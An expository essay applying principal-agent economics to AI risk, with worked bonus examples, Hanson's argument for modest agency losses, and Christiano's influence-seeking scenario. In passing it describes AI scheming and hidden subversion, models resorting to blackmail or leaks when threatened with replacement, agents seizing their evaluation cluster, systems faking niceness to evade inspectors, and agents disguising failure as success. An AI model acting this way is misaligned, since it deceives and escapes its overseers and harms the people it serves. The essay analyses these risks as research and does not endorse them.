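# The principal-agent framing of AI risk: delegating to AI agents whose capability and cooperativeness are uncertain

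## What principal-agent models say, and who the principals and agents are in AI

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it, and the agent knows more or wants something different. The principal lives with the result. For example, a shareholder relies on a manager, and a house buyer relies on an estate agent who may want to collect the fee with little effort. Economists have built mathematical models of such relationships since the 1970s. Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed these models because AI systems now act as well as answer questions. They browse, buy, run software and send messages for people who see little of what the systems do. Anyone who delegates to such a system has to ask whether it can do the job and whether it will, as an employer does with a new recruit, but with far less experience to go on.

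Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and delegates some decision-making authority to the agent. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will not always decide as the principal would. The principal can spend money on monitoring, which includes observing the agent and steering it through budget limits, pay policies and operating rules. The agent can spend money on bonding, which means reassuring the principal, for instance by guaranteeing compensation for any harm. Some divergence will usually remain, and its cost to the principal is called the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring, bonding and residual loss. For a company that uses an AI system, they would include the hours its staff spend reading the system's logs, the cost of any guarantee behind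 the system, and the losses from bad decisions that still occur. Jensen and Meckling thought it generally impossible to secure perfect decisions at no cost, and they held that a manager who falls short of maximising the firm's value may still be part of an efficient arrangement.

The principal can lack two kinds of information. With hidden action, or moral hazard, the principal cannot observe what the agent does after taking on the task, as when an employer cannot tell whether an employee is working. With hidden type, or adverse selection, the principal does not know before delegating what the agent can do or what it wants. The standard example is the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a middling price, so the owners of good cars withdraw. For an AI system, type covers both capability (the actions it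 can carry out and the information it can use) and cooperativeness (how far it serves its principal's aims when it could do otherwise). Much of the literature calls cooperativeness "alignment".

An agency rent is what the agent gains beyond the minimum that would make it do the task if the principal could see everything. Agency loss is the value the principal loses compared with having a perfectly informed and faithful agent. People often treat the two as equal, which is correct in simple cases.

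### Where rents come from

Suppose a task pays the principal 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The task succeeds with probability 0.4 if the agent makes no effort. Effort costs the agent 10 and raises the probability to 0.8. Both parties care only about expected money, the agent would earn nothing elsewhere, and the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

If the principal can see effort, it pays 10 for effort and keeps 80 − 10 = 70. If it sees only success or failure, it has to pay for success and hope that this brings forth effort. Call the bonus *b*. The agent will work only if working leaves it at least as well off as idling:

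0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*, and so *b* ≥ 25.

With a bonus of 25, the agent expects 0.8 × 25 = 20 in pay and bears a cost of 10, which leaves it a rent of 10. The principal expects 80 − 20 = 60. It would rather be able to observe effort, but 60 is still more than the 40 it would get from an agent that is paid nothing and makes no effort.

If the agent also pays 10 up front for the right to do the job, its expected gain falls to zero and the principal is back at 70. The agent's reason to work is unchanged because the bonus is still 25.

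| Arrangement | Principal expects | Agent expects, after its costs |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no effort | 40 | 0 |
| Visible effort, paid at cost | 70 | 0 |
| Hidden effort, bonus of 25 | 60 | 10 |
| Hidden effort, bonus of 25, agent pays 10 up front | 70 | 0 |

An agent's rent depends on limited liability, a bound on how much the agent can be made to pay when things go wrong, as well as on the principal's inability to monitor effort properly. In the last row of the table, effort is as hidden as before, but the rent is gone. If an agent can lose nothing, the principal can reward it but not fine it, and an idle agent will sometimes collect the reward by luck. At a bonus of 25, an idle worker expects 0.4 × 25 = 10, so the principal has to leave the worker at least that much. More generally, if effort costs *c* and raises the chance of success from *p* to *q*, the rent is *pc*/(*q* − *p*).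 When idleness never succeeds, *p* is zero and so is the rent, because success is then proof of effort.

Monitoring still affects the size of the rent. Suppose a free inspection catches half of all idlers, never accuses anyone who worked, and cancels the bonus of anyone it catches. A bonus of about 16.7 is then enough to make working worthwhile, and the rent falls from 10 to about 3.3. If the inspection catches every idler, the rent disappears, even with limited liability.

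Competition between agents does not by itself remove the agency rent. A rival agent may offer to do the job for a bonus of 15, but the principal should turn it down. At that bonus, effort brings the agent an extra 0.4 × 15 = 6 and costs it 10, so the agent will not make the effort. Rivals can compete the rent away only if they can pay something in advance, which is why an agency rent is not simply a monopoly rent.

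Hidden type also produces rents. Suppose the principal can now see effort, but effort costs some agents 10 and others 4, and only each agent knows its own cost. A principal who wants effort from every agent must pay each of them 10, so the low-cost agents gain 6. An entry fee does not recover the 6, because any fee the high-cost agents would accept still leaves the low-cost agents 6 ahead. Competition does work here, because low-cost agents can undercut one another and the principal can check that they do what they promised.

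Evidence that agents earn small rents is not, by itself, evidence that principals suffer small losses, because a principal may decide that the rent is not worth paying. If success is worth 40 instead of 100 in the earlier example with hidden effort and no up-front payment, effort adds 16 to the expected result at a cost of 10, so a faithful agent would make it. But the bonus needed to secure that effort costs the principal 20, which is more than the 16 it gains. The principal therefore pays nothing and gets 16 from an idle agent, when a faithful one would have brought 22 after the cost of effort. The agency loss is 6 and the rent is zero. Rent and loss also differ when the agent dislikes risk, since it will want compensation for staking its own money on an uncertain result.

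An AI system draws no salary, so any claim that it earns rents must specify what it gains. This might be computing power, continued operation, or freedom to pursue something its principal did not ask for. The system also owns nothing it could put down as a deposit, which would place it in the third row of the table rather than the fourth, if the table applies to AI systems at all.

### Who delegates to whom

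The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), an early attempt to sort out these relationships, describes two agency problems, which John Danaher summarised the same year for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In the first, the sponsors of an AI project must make sure that the engineers they hire serve the sponsors' interests. This is a familiar problem between people, though sometimes a hard one. In the second, the engineers must make sure that the AI they build pursues the goals they intended, even after it passes some threshold of intelligence and competence. Bostrom calls this the control problem and, on Danaher's account, regards it as unique and exceptionally difficult.

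The remedies that Bostrom considers fall under capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it pursues. One form of capability control closely resembles the bonus above. The designers make the AI's only final goal to receive secret strings of numbers, or tokens, which they hand over one at a time for good behaviour. The next token is worth so much more to the AI than all later ones that even a slightly higher risk of losing it should deter misconduct. Bostrom worries that the AI might come to distrust the people who hold the tokens and take precautions against them, and that those people might be unable to tell whether its work benefits them. He also insists that any control must be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards, whereas an employer can usually still dismiss a bad hire.

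The AI industry has a longer chain of principals and agents than the sponsors, engineers and single AI that were reasonable for a thought experiment. A developer trains an AI system, a deployer (such as a bank or hospital) puts it to work, and a user gives it tasks. Above them are the public and the regulator that is supposed to act for it. Below them, AI systems increasingly pass parts of their tasks to other AI systems.

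| Principal | Agent | What the principal does not know beforehand | What the principal does not see afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Regulator | The officials' expertise, and whose interests they favour | How hard they enforce the rules, and what they concede to firms |
| Regulator | Developer | How dangerous a new system is, and how seriously the firm takes safety | Which tests the firm skipped, and how it uses its systems internally |
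| Deployer | Developer | What data and training went into the system | Quiet changes to the system, and faults that the firm keeps to itself |
| Developer | AI system | Abilities and aims that training produced and tests missed | What the system does over a long task, and reasoning that it leaves unwritten |
| User | Deployer | Which system the user is dealing with, and on what instructions | What becomes of the user's data, and whether the instructions change |
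| User | AI system | Whether it can do the task, and whether it will do it as asked | Which steps it took, which it skipped, and which permissions it used |
| AI system | AI sub-agent | The sub-agent's reliability | What the sub-agent read and did, and what it left out of its report |

The word "agent" is a little loose in the regulator's row, since a developer does not work for its regulator in any ordinary sense. The models still apply because the regulator wants a certain result, the firm has the information and makes the decisions, and the regulator can only set rules and penalties.

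Most parties in the table are both principals and agents. The same is true in corporations, as Jensen and Meckling noticed. A manager needs the cooperation of divisional vice presidents but cannot control them perfectly, so he loses some resources to their private ends, just as the shareholders lose some to his. Jensen and Meckling concluded that agency costs arise at every level, but admitted that the lower levels are harder to analyse because people there seldom put their obligations to each other in writing. They also warned against treating a firm as a person with intentions, since they saw it as a legal fiction through which many individuals contract with one another. The warning applies to every row that names a "developer", because a developer includes investors, managers, safety researchers and sales staff who may want quite different things. Bostrom's problem of sponsors and engineers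 also arises within the developer.

Some of what a principal would like to know about an AI system is unknown to every human in the chain, so nobody benefits from keeping it hidden. Akerlof's seller knows that the car is bad and keeps quiet, but a developer that sells access to an AI system may not know that the system will misbehave in some unusual situation. In that case, the deployer learns nothing by demanding candour.

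The AI system also answers to several principals at once, since the developer, deployer and user all give it instructions, and these can conflict. Even a single principal's instructions leave a great deal open. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify whether the agent may use any platform, when it must report back or ask for consent, whether it may delegate parts of the work to other agents, human or artificial, or who is liable if somebody gets hurt. Economists would treat it as an incomplete contract, an agreement that does not specify what should happen in every situation. Kolt also draws on the common law of agency because, in his view, economic theory is good at exposing the structure of such problems, while the law has centuries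 of principles for tackling them. He argues that the usual economic remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents whose decisions people cannot interpret and which work at unprecedented speed and scale.

### Two attempts to map the models onto AI

*Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) studies the part of the chain where an organisation, the principal, adopts a language model, the agent. A language model is a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The paper divides adoption into five phases and identifies what is hidden in each. While the organisation gathers training data and chooses a model, the problem is hidden type, because its data scientists cannot tell how good an enormous dataset is or what a ready-made model has learned. The problem becomes hidden action when the organisation trains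 the model further and then puts it into service.

Kaltenpoth and Müller match each problem with its textbook remedies. The remedies for hidden type are screening and signalling. In screening, the principal designs tests or choices that make agents of different types reveal themselves. Here the organisation runs its own benchmarks or attacks the model with prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. In signalling, the information comes from the agent's side, as with the published documentation known as a model card. For hidden action, they recommend incentives and monitoring, for instance by a second model that checks the first one's output. Their clearest example of an incentive is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score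 well. They liken the score to a project manager's bonus.

The framework is a useful checklist for data scientists, and Kaltenpoth and Müller claim little more for it. They built it from existing literature reviews and did not test whether the remedies reduce any loss. Some of its analogies fit better than others. A bonus gives an employee a reason to act differently without changing what the employee wants, whereas training changes the model itself. A model card is supposed to signal the model's type, but it comes from the developer, who has a product to sell, and not from the model. Much of what the framework classes as hidden action also involves no conflict of interest. A model that invents a court case may lack the capability to do better, in which case incentives would not help. Kaltenpoth and Müller also find no agency problem directly related to alignment in the opening phase, when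 the organisation defines what it wants from the model, though anyone who thinks people are bad at saying what they want would look for problems there first.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) examines the bottom of the delegation chain, where a supervising AI splits a task among sub-agents and combines their answers. Each sub-agent has its own prompt, tools and working memory, so it picks up information that the supervisor never receives. A human principal doesn't have time to read everything, since checking a long piece of work can take longer than doing it. The reasoning that a model writes out also may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. An AI principal has more time, but its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is limited, and language models tend to lose track of details in long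 texts. Neither kind of principal can tell from a sub-agent's internal calculations what it is trying to do. Rauba and colleagues add that if full observation were easy, there would be little reason to delegate.

Private information becomes harmful when sub-agents have conflicting aims and don't report truthfully. Rauba and colleagues define scheming as deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance an aim the principal does not share. AI safety researchers distinguish covert subversion, where a system secretly works against its principal now, from deferred subversion, where it behaves well until people trust it with more power. Rauba and colleagues consider both labels unnecessary, since covert subversion is hidden action and deferred subversion is hidden type. They concede that the line between the two is blurry because nobody signs a contract with a language model, and they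 propose treating the moment of public deployment as the equivalent of signing.

Translating principal-agent models to AI is sound within limits, and it lets researchers use decades of work on screening and incentives. The further claim that scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring depends on the sub-agent already having a conflicting aim. The evidence cited for such aims comes largely from simulated settings in which models faced a conflict of goals or the threat of replacement. In those settings, models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail or leaks in at least some cases. These results show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often a sub-agent doing routine work, such as summarising invoices, has a conflicting aim.

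They are less convincing when they answer the objection that language models may not be rational actors of the kind economists describe. They argue that the assumption of utility maximisation fits AI better than it fits people, because developers train these systems to optimise an objective. But the training process optimises that objective, and the resulting system may maximise the same objective, a different one, or nothing consistent. The principal's uncertainty about the agent includes not knowing which of these is true.

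In the worked example, the principal could set the bonus at 25 only because it knew that the agent had two options, effort and idleness, and knew the cost and the odds of success for each. Most textbook models assume the principal knows this. With an AI system, the principal can't be sure what the options are. If the system can also make a failure look like a success at a cost of 2, the bonus of 25 will reward it for doing so.

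## The view that agency theory predicts modest losses from capable AI

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks economists already know a good deal about relying on clever agents, and that most of it is reassuring. He made his case in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a blog post replying to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that people would gradually lose control of their society to AI systems pursuing easily measured goals or their own influence. Hanson read Christiano as predicting that AI agents, as they became more capable, would take so much for themselves and serve their principals so badly that people would end up catastrophically worse off. He knew of nothing in the academic work on agency that supported this prediction.

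### From ordinary agency problems to the burden of argument

Hanson starts from the familiar point that agents can earn rents when their knowledge and actions are hidden from both the principal and rival agents. He calls the principal's loss "agency failure."

Hanson treats it as a plausible default that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the activity, though he does not derive this from a model. Suppose a perfectly faithful manager would earn an investor 100, but an equally capable AI system earns her only 80 because of agency problems. If a more capable system could earn 200 and losses grow in proportion, she will lose 40 and keep 160, twice as much as before. She would do worse with the more capable system only if it lost her more than 120, so losses would have to grow more than sixfold while the potential gain doubled.

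Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide information and actions from principals and from one another, and when results are a poor guide to effort. Management is also harder when the principal or the agent is impatient or risk-averse, when agents coordinate easily, and when an agent is unique, since no rival can replace it or explain what it is doing. Hanson also lists the principal's power to threaten more extreme outcomes, which is odd because a penalty for failure would have shrunk the agent's rent in the earlier bonus example.

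Greater intelligence is not on the list. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational and reason correctly in every situation, which Hanson takes to mean that they are infinitely smart. Yet the rents and losses in these models are typically modest, which would be surprising if intelligence alone made agents ruinous.

Hanson adds the condition "all else equal", but a more intelligent agent may also be better at hiding what it does, harder for rivals to check, or quicker to coordinate with other agents, all of which are on his list. So someone could accept that intelligence does no harm by itself and still expect more intelligent agents to cause more trouble.

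Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom and understands much less than any competent adviser. He thinks it far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a cleverer adviser, or when all the available advisers become cleverer. He finds it even less obvious that the child does worst when the advisers are as clever as possible, and he suspects the opposite. Weak principals have always relied on more capable agents, and the agent's competence is usually a benefit, since even a loyal adviser can do serious harm through incompetence.

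The example relies on intuition, however, and Hanson cites no record of how child monarchs fared. His claim is also about averages, so it could hold even if cleverer chancellors made most reigns better and a few much worse. A young monarch usually had relatives, bishops and rival nobles who understood roughly what the chancellor was doing. The comparison with AI works best if people have advisers about as capable as the AI system who can watch it for them.

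Hanson concedes that relations between humans and AI might be special in some way that justifies Christiano's fear. But he thinks the burden of argument lies with those who say so, because economists have studied so many agency relationships. He cites the 234,000 papers that Google Scholar lists with the keyword "principal-agent". That count doesn't measure how often economists have studied a principal far less able than its agent.

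Critics later said Hanson believed that this literature provides strong evidence against very high rents. He replied that he had not said so and quoted his sentence about the burden of argument. He was right that the two claims differ, because a lack of support for a prediction counts against it only if researchers have looked at the kind of case in which it would come true. But the critics' reading was understandable, because Hanson had also told Christiano in the post that his fear "doesn't fit with" the literature on agency failures. A few months later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said he had simply denied the assumption that agency problems get worse when the agent is smart.

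### Which fears Hanson denies

People who discuss AI and agency often conflate three fears: that AI systems will grow rich from their earnings, that they will extract large rents, and that delegating to them will leave people worse off than not delegating.

Hanson accepts that AI systems could grow rich by earning. If they are paid and can own property, they may save and invest until they hold most of the world's capital. In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he adds that their share of wealth might rise because they are more patient or productive than people, or less exposed to theft. None of this requires an agency problem, because a perfectly faithful system could also save its wages. But Hanson expects those wages to stay near subsistence because more AI systems are easy to make. If a person or firm owns the system, the owner can collect its earnings, much as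 slave owners took most of what slaves produced beyond their keep. An owned system can then build wealth for itself only from its agency rent.

In the Quillette essay, Hanson also accepts that AI systems will probably extract rents, because they would be closer to the important work than their owners, who might be unable to track or understand it. Owners would have to offer incentives to limit this, as they already do with human managers. If rents grow in proportion to the activity, they could become enormous in absolute terms. But Hanson objects to the idea that rents rise with the gap in intelligence between AI systems and people, writing that the economics literature "so far offers no support for this claim". He held the same position in 2019. It is in slight tension with his remark about owners who cannot understand the work, since a wider gap in intelligence would presumably leave more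 owners in that position.

Hanson denies that economics gives any reason to expect people to end up worse off because their agents became more capable. Large rents alone would not make them worse off. In the investor's case, the better system could take half of the 200 and still leave her with more than the old one did. Small rents do not guarantee small losses either, since an AI system might delete a company's only copy of its accounts to free some disk space.

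Hanson expects the worst failures to resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners. He thinks such events usually do not threaten the rest of the world, and that AI developers and their customers would suffer most of the harm from mistakes. That gives them good reason to test and monitor their systems, including in unusual situations and for deception. Where outsiders might suffer more, he would consider extending liability law and perhaps requiring insurance.

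### A rational agent with options nobody listed

The argument is weakest where it treats perfectly rational agents as infinitely smart. In a standard model, a perfectly rational agent picks the best option from a list that the principal also knows. That agent could not choose better, but a more capable AI system might find an option that nobody had listed.

In the bonus example from the previous section, suppose the agent can disguise a failure as a success at a cost of 2, and the principal, unaware of this, offers the usual bonus of 25. The agent does best by idling and disguising any failure that results. It then collects 25 for certain and needs the disguise six times out of ten, so it expects to gain 25 − 0.6 × 2 = 23.8, compared with 10 from honest work. The principal still gets 40 on average from the task and keeps 15 after paying the bonus.

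A principal who knew about the trick would not offer the bonus, because the agent would always prefer to idle and cheat, however large the bonus was. The principal would pay nothing and keep 40.

| What the agent can do, and what the principal knows | Bonus | Principal expects | Agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot disguise failure | 25 | 60 | 10 |
| The agent can disguise failure, and the principal knows | 0 | 40 | 0 |
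| The agent can disguise failure, and the principal does not know | 25 | 15 | 23.8 |
| As above, and each disguised failure costs the principal a further 50 | 25 | −15 | 23.8 |

The principal might lose more in the last row because it builds on work that nobody did. In that row, it would have done better not to delegate. The agent is perfectly rational in every row, so its rationality cannot explain the difference.

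A principal who knows all of the agent's options, and can decline to hire it, never expects to lose by delegating. Economists who assume such a principal have already ruled out the outcome that Hanson says their work does not support, so the modest losses in standard models are not evidence that AI systems won't discover disastrous options. An argument that they will discover such options would need evidence about AI.

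Hanson has replied to such objections by pointing out that real employers often fail to foresee what their staff might do. If models that ignore this were missing a large part of real agency problems, he argues, economists would have had plenty of room to write better ones. He thinks anyone who raises this objection about AI should therefore either explain why AI is different or contribute the missing models. A few models of unaware principals do exist, but economists whom his critics consulted thought the conclusions followed too directly from the assumptions to teach much. Hanson answered that supply and demand is also a simple model, and a useful one. He added that people have made thousands of complaints about unproven assumptions in economics, and could make the same complaint about theory in any field.

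That last reply answers a general distrust of models, but the table shows how much of the reassurance depends on one specific assumption. His stronger point is that human employers are often taken by surprise, and most of their firms survive. But employers have centuries of experience with the ways people cheat, and most embezzlers use old tricks. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems.

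Hanson has also claimed that some models pair a principal of limited reasoning ability with a perfectly rational agent, and that these models don't show huge additional rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, he offered Google Scholar searches and links to three papers. The reader reported that all three limited either the agent's reasoning alone or both sides' reasoning equally. Critics who searched the literature and consulted specialists found only two papers in which the principal was the more limited party. That is little evidence for Hanson's prediction about how ordinary people will fare with far more capable agents, or for the opposite prediction. Economists have since begun to study AI directly, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys recent work and open questions.

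### The case for waiting

Hanson's advice to wait does not depend on his view of rents. He argued in 2019 that even if agency problems with AI turn out to be unusually severe, people should not try to solve them long before they know the details. He told AI Impacts that people will know more later and will still have the resources they save now. Useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs, he said, and abstract descriptions of AI leave out how people will buy it, use it and fit it into the economy. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He also worried that premature alarm would teach the public to ignore later warnings.

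Hanson made an exception for the possibility that human-level AI would arrive all at once and without warning, since people could then prepare only beforehand. If the average wait were two centuries and there were no way to tell when it would come, the chance of its arriving next year would be half a percent, which he considered high enough to act on. But he expected ample warning because he thinks innovation consists mostly of many small steps. He still wanted some work to continue, and suggested that a dozen people might be enough to keep asking whether the time had come, or perhaps 100 if their work also advanced other subjects, such as decision theory.

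Hanson repeated the advice in a June 2022 essay, "Why Not Wait?", which Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists among Hanson's main writings on AI. In an online discussion of the essay, *Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, one commenter objected that many people, including Christiano, expect gradual progress and still fear that AI systems will seize power. The objection is fair, because gradual progress gives people more time to notice a problem but does not ensure that they can fix it.

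The advice to wait also rested on Hanson's 2019 belief that human-level AI was at least a century away. He still favoured waiting in 2023, when he wrote that AI systems were too weak to do harm and that people knew almost nothing about how future ones would work.

Hanson told his interviewers that people should usually wait until a problem shows itself "in a substantial form", and there are now AI agents to study. In a comment under his 2019 post, a co-author of *Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) agreed with him about the need for evidence and described an experiment with two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. A more serious case came in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano discussed the incident in lectures that year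 and called for immediate action (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). People can reject Christiano's estimate of the danger and still conclude that Hanson's condition for starting work has been met.

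## The view that the worst losses fall outside agency models

Hanson asked whether more capable agents would take so much from their principals that the principals ended up worse off. Paul Christiano, whose fears prompted the question, thinks the serious losses could come from somewhere else. AI systems might take ordinary rents, and people might keep gaining from delegation for a while, before anything terrible happened. Carlier and Davidson (2020), critics of Hanson whose account of his views he disputed, asked Christiano and several economists about this for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They concluded that existing agency models provide little evidence for or against the main stories about AI catastrophe.

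### Christiano's two-part scenario

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described a failure in a world that already uses AI widely, but where nobody has worked out how to make AI systems try to do what people want. He offered this slower failure in place of the stock picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

Part of the trouble is that some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was good. Police can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and an investor can measure wealth on paper more easily than real control over resources. Institutions already favour what they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning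 to strengthen this tendency because it can search an enormous range of strategies for anything that raises a score.

People will therefore give AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Profit is a decent proxy for service to customers until the easiest remaining way to raise it is to manipulate them or capture the regulator. A police force judged on complaints can improve its score by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints. At first people notice such abuses, improve the measures and forbid the worst tricks. Once the economy is too complicated for human reasoning, people also rely on systems shaped by trial and error to fix the measures and prevent abuses, and those systems pursue something measurable too. Well-informed people disagree about whether things are going well, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. In the short run, Christiano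 admits, this looks much like corporate lobbying or agency problems in human institutions, but eventually people can no longer influence where their society is going.

The other part of the scenario is about systems that seek influence for themselves. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence and understood its situation would score well, because good scores lead people to use it more. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such a system. He worries that a wide variety of goals would make influence useful, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. He finds it reassuring that training changes systems gradually, because a system might acquire roughly the right aims before it was sophisticated enough to fake them. On balance, he thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

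Influence-seeking behavior in AI systems could be hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Inspectors can catch an influence-seeking system only while they understand more than it does, and AI inspectors may seek influence themselves. Early failures, such as an automated company running off with its customers' money, could serve as warnings. But a society that is good at containing small failures might never get the warning that a medium-sized one would provide.

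According to *What failure looks like*, the danger becomes acute when people depend so heavily on automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system then has more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour. A war or a serious cyberattack might trigger such a catastrophe. Christiano also describes a quiet version, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that people could not simply change their minds after delegating to a hundred billion AI workers, because the workers could stop them and almost nobody doing anything in the world would want to go back.

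### Ordinary rents and a later loss

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implied extremely high agency rents, and he said it did not. Rents make AI systems collectively richer, and people, who had been the only powerful group, gain a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. He thought people would lose something even without a conflict, because they care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth.

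Modest rents could have this effect. Suppose people start with 100 and entrust it to AI systems that earn 10% a year. The systems keep one percentage point of that return as rent and invest it at the same 10%, and people save the rest. The rent is always a tenth of what people's money earns, so it grows in proportion to the activity, as Hanson would expect. After *t* years, people own 100 × 1.09<sup>*t*</sup> out of a total of 100 × 1.10<sup>*t*</sup>.

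| Years | People own | AI systems own | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 25 | 862 | 221 | 80% |
| 50 | 7,436 | 4,303 | 63% |
| 76 | 69,900 | 70,000 | 50% |

After 76 years people are about 700 times richer, and if their own investments would have earned 2%, they were right to delegate every year. But AI systems now own half of everything. Whether people then suffer an absolute loss depends on what the systems do with their half, which can't be inferred from the rate of rent.

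The example favours Christiano's argument by letting AI systems hold property and save for decades. Carlier and Davidson point out that people may switch a system off after each task, which would limit what it could carry forward. They ask what traits a system would need for it to make sense to say that it accumulates rents, which it might do by saving money, buying computer hardware or gaining influence over people. If AI systems can extract little or nothing, they would not expect those systems to have much influence over the future. They therefore consider the size of rents crucial, even though Christiano's argument does not require rents of unusual size.

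They illustrate the later loss with a worker who uses her wages to buy a gun and eventually shoots her employer. A model of working and shirking would not count the shooting as rent, however bad it is for the employer. They are right about the models, which usually end when the agent has done the job and collected the pay. But the concept of agency loss is broader, because it compares the actual agent with a perfectly faithful one, and a faithful worker would not have shot her employer. An economist could write a longer model in which the agent saves its rents and later chooses between work and revolt, but would need a source other than agency theory for the probability that the agent prefers revolt.

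Christiano's answer is also milder than his original post. Carlier and Davidson call Hanson's reading reasonable because Christiano had written that proxies would "come apart" and that people would get richer "for a while", which suggests they later get poorer. An economy in which companies turn to extortion and theft does not sound like one where people lose only in relative terms. Carlier and Davidson are also unsure why anyone should care about a share of influence rather than the total amount. They suggest that influence may be zero-sum, so more for AI systems means less for people.

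### Accidents and unawareness

Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, which they associate with Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, one system quickly becomes far more capable than any other system or person. Its designers give it a simple goal, and it pursues the goal in a way that violates their intentions, perhaps badly enough to derail civilisation. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, describes the dangers in this scenario as "accidents". Agency theory looks more relevant here than to Christiano's scenario, because the harm occurs while the agent is doing the task its principal gave it.

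But the accident scenario is about an action that the principal has overlooked, and nearly all agency models rule out such oversights by assumption.

Carlier and Davidson asked the microeconomist Daniel Garrett about a case they had slightly misremembered from a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In Russell's version, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it finds a fast chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Garrett said such a model was easy to write down. If the principal rewards lower carbon dioxide and thinks carbon sequestration is the only way to lower it, she may end up paying the agent to use another method that kills everyone. The conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions that economists may have seen little reason to study the case. Garrett warned against taking the literature to mean that such outcomes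 cannot happen.

A few economists have studied what they call unawareness, which Zhao (2010) distinguishes from uncertainty in *Unawareness and Contracts*. Someone who is uncertain about tomorrow's weather knows that she does not know it, but someone who is unaware of a possibility does not know about it, does not know that she does not know, and so on without end.

Unawareness is awkward to model because economists normally represent knowledge with a complete list of possible states of the world. On plausible assumptions, a person who knows that something on the complete list must happen cannot be unaware of anything. The solution is to remove a whole question from the person's picture of the world. In Zhao's example, a worker considering a job thinks only about whether the salary is high or low. The working conditions can also be good or bad, so there are four possible jobs, but the worker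 sees only two and doesn't know that a question is missing.

Most of these models make the agent the unaware party. Chen and Zhao (2013), in *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions*, assume an "omniscient" principal who knows exactly what the agent has overlooked and decides what to mention in the contract. A naive agent takes the offer at face value, while a warier one asks why anybody would make it and may refuse. Chen and Zhao connect the two cases with the probability that a strange offer is a trap and not a mistake. The agent behaves naively when this probability is 0 and treats every strange offer as a trap when it is 1.

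In one such model (Auster 2013), the principal does best to tell the agent about unlikely events that carry a lot of information about the agent's effort. Von Thadden and Zhao (2012), in *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, find that a principal may prefer to keep an agent ignorant of some options, because an agent who knows about them may need costly incentives not to misuse them. An AI accident reverses these roles, because the unaware party is the principal, who wrote the instructions.

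Zhao (2008), in *Moral Hazard With Unawareness*, does allow the principal to be unaware, and either side can be surprised after signing. Carlier and Davidson describe one model in which an employer does not realise that a worker can improve short-run results at the expense of the firm's future. The worker gains by doing this and the employer loses. Carlier and Davidson thought this result followed directly from the assumptions, as Garrett had said.

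They doubted that more elaborate models would help, because people disagree about the assumptions behind them. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for example, thinks that simple terms in a system's objective could easily rule out harmful actions. If he built a superintelligent system on that principle, he could not use an agency model to check whether he had overlooked anything, because anyone modelling the case would have to guess what the system could do.

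In *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, Hanson answers that a simple model can still be useful. One of the post's two authors conceded that consulting more economists might have turned up more disagreement. Hanson is right that Garrett's remark does not make the models useless. The earlier example of an agent that could disguise failure was almost trivial, yet it showed that a bonus meant to protect the principal could leave her worse off than paying nothing. Economists have also studied how much an agent will reveal to a principal who does not know all of its options. The answer isn't obvious, because an agent can sometimes gain freedom by holding options back. But a model can help people write better contracts without helping them estimate how likely a disaster is.

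AI developers have heard that a system might do something terrible that nobody has thought of. Carlier and Davidson suggest that a principal who assigns some probability to this, without knowing what the action would be, is more realistic than one who is completely unaware. In a war, or under strong competition, such a principal might still gain on average by delegating while humanity as a whole lost. Carlier and Davidson expect economic models to confirm this, though models of harm to third parties would be more suitable than agency models.

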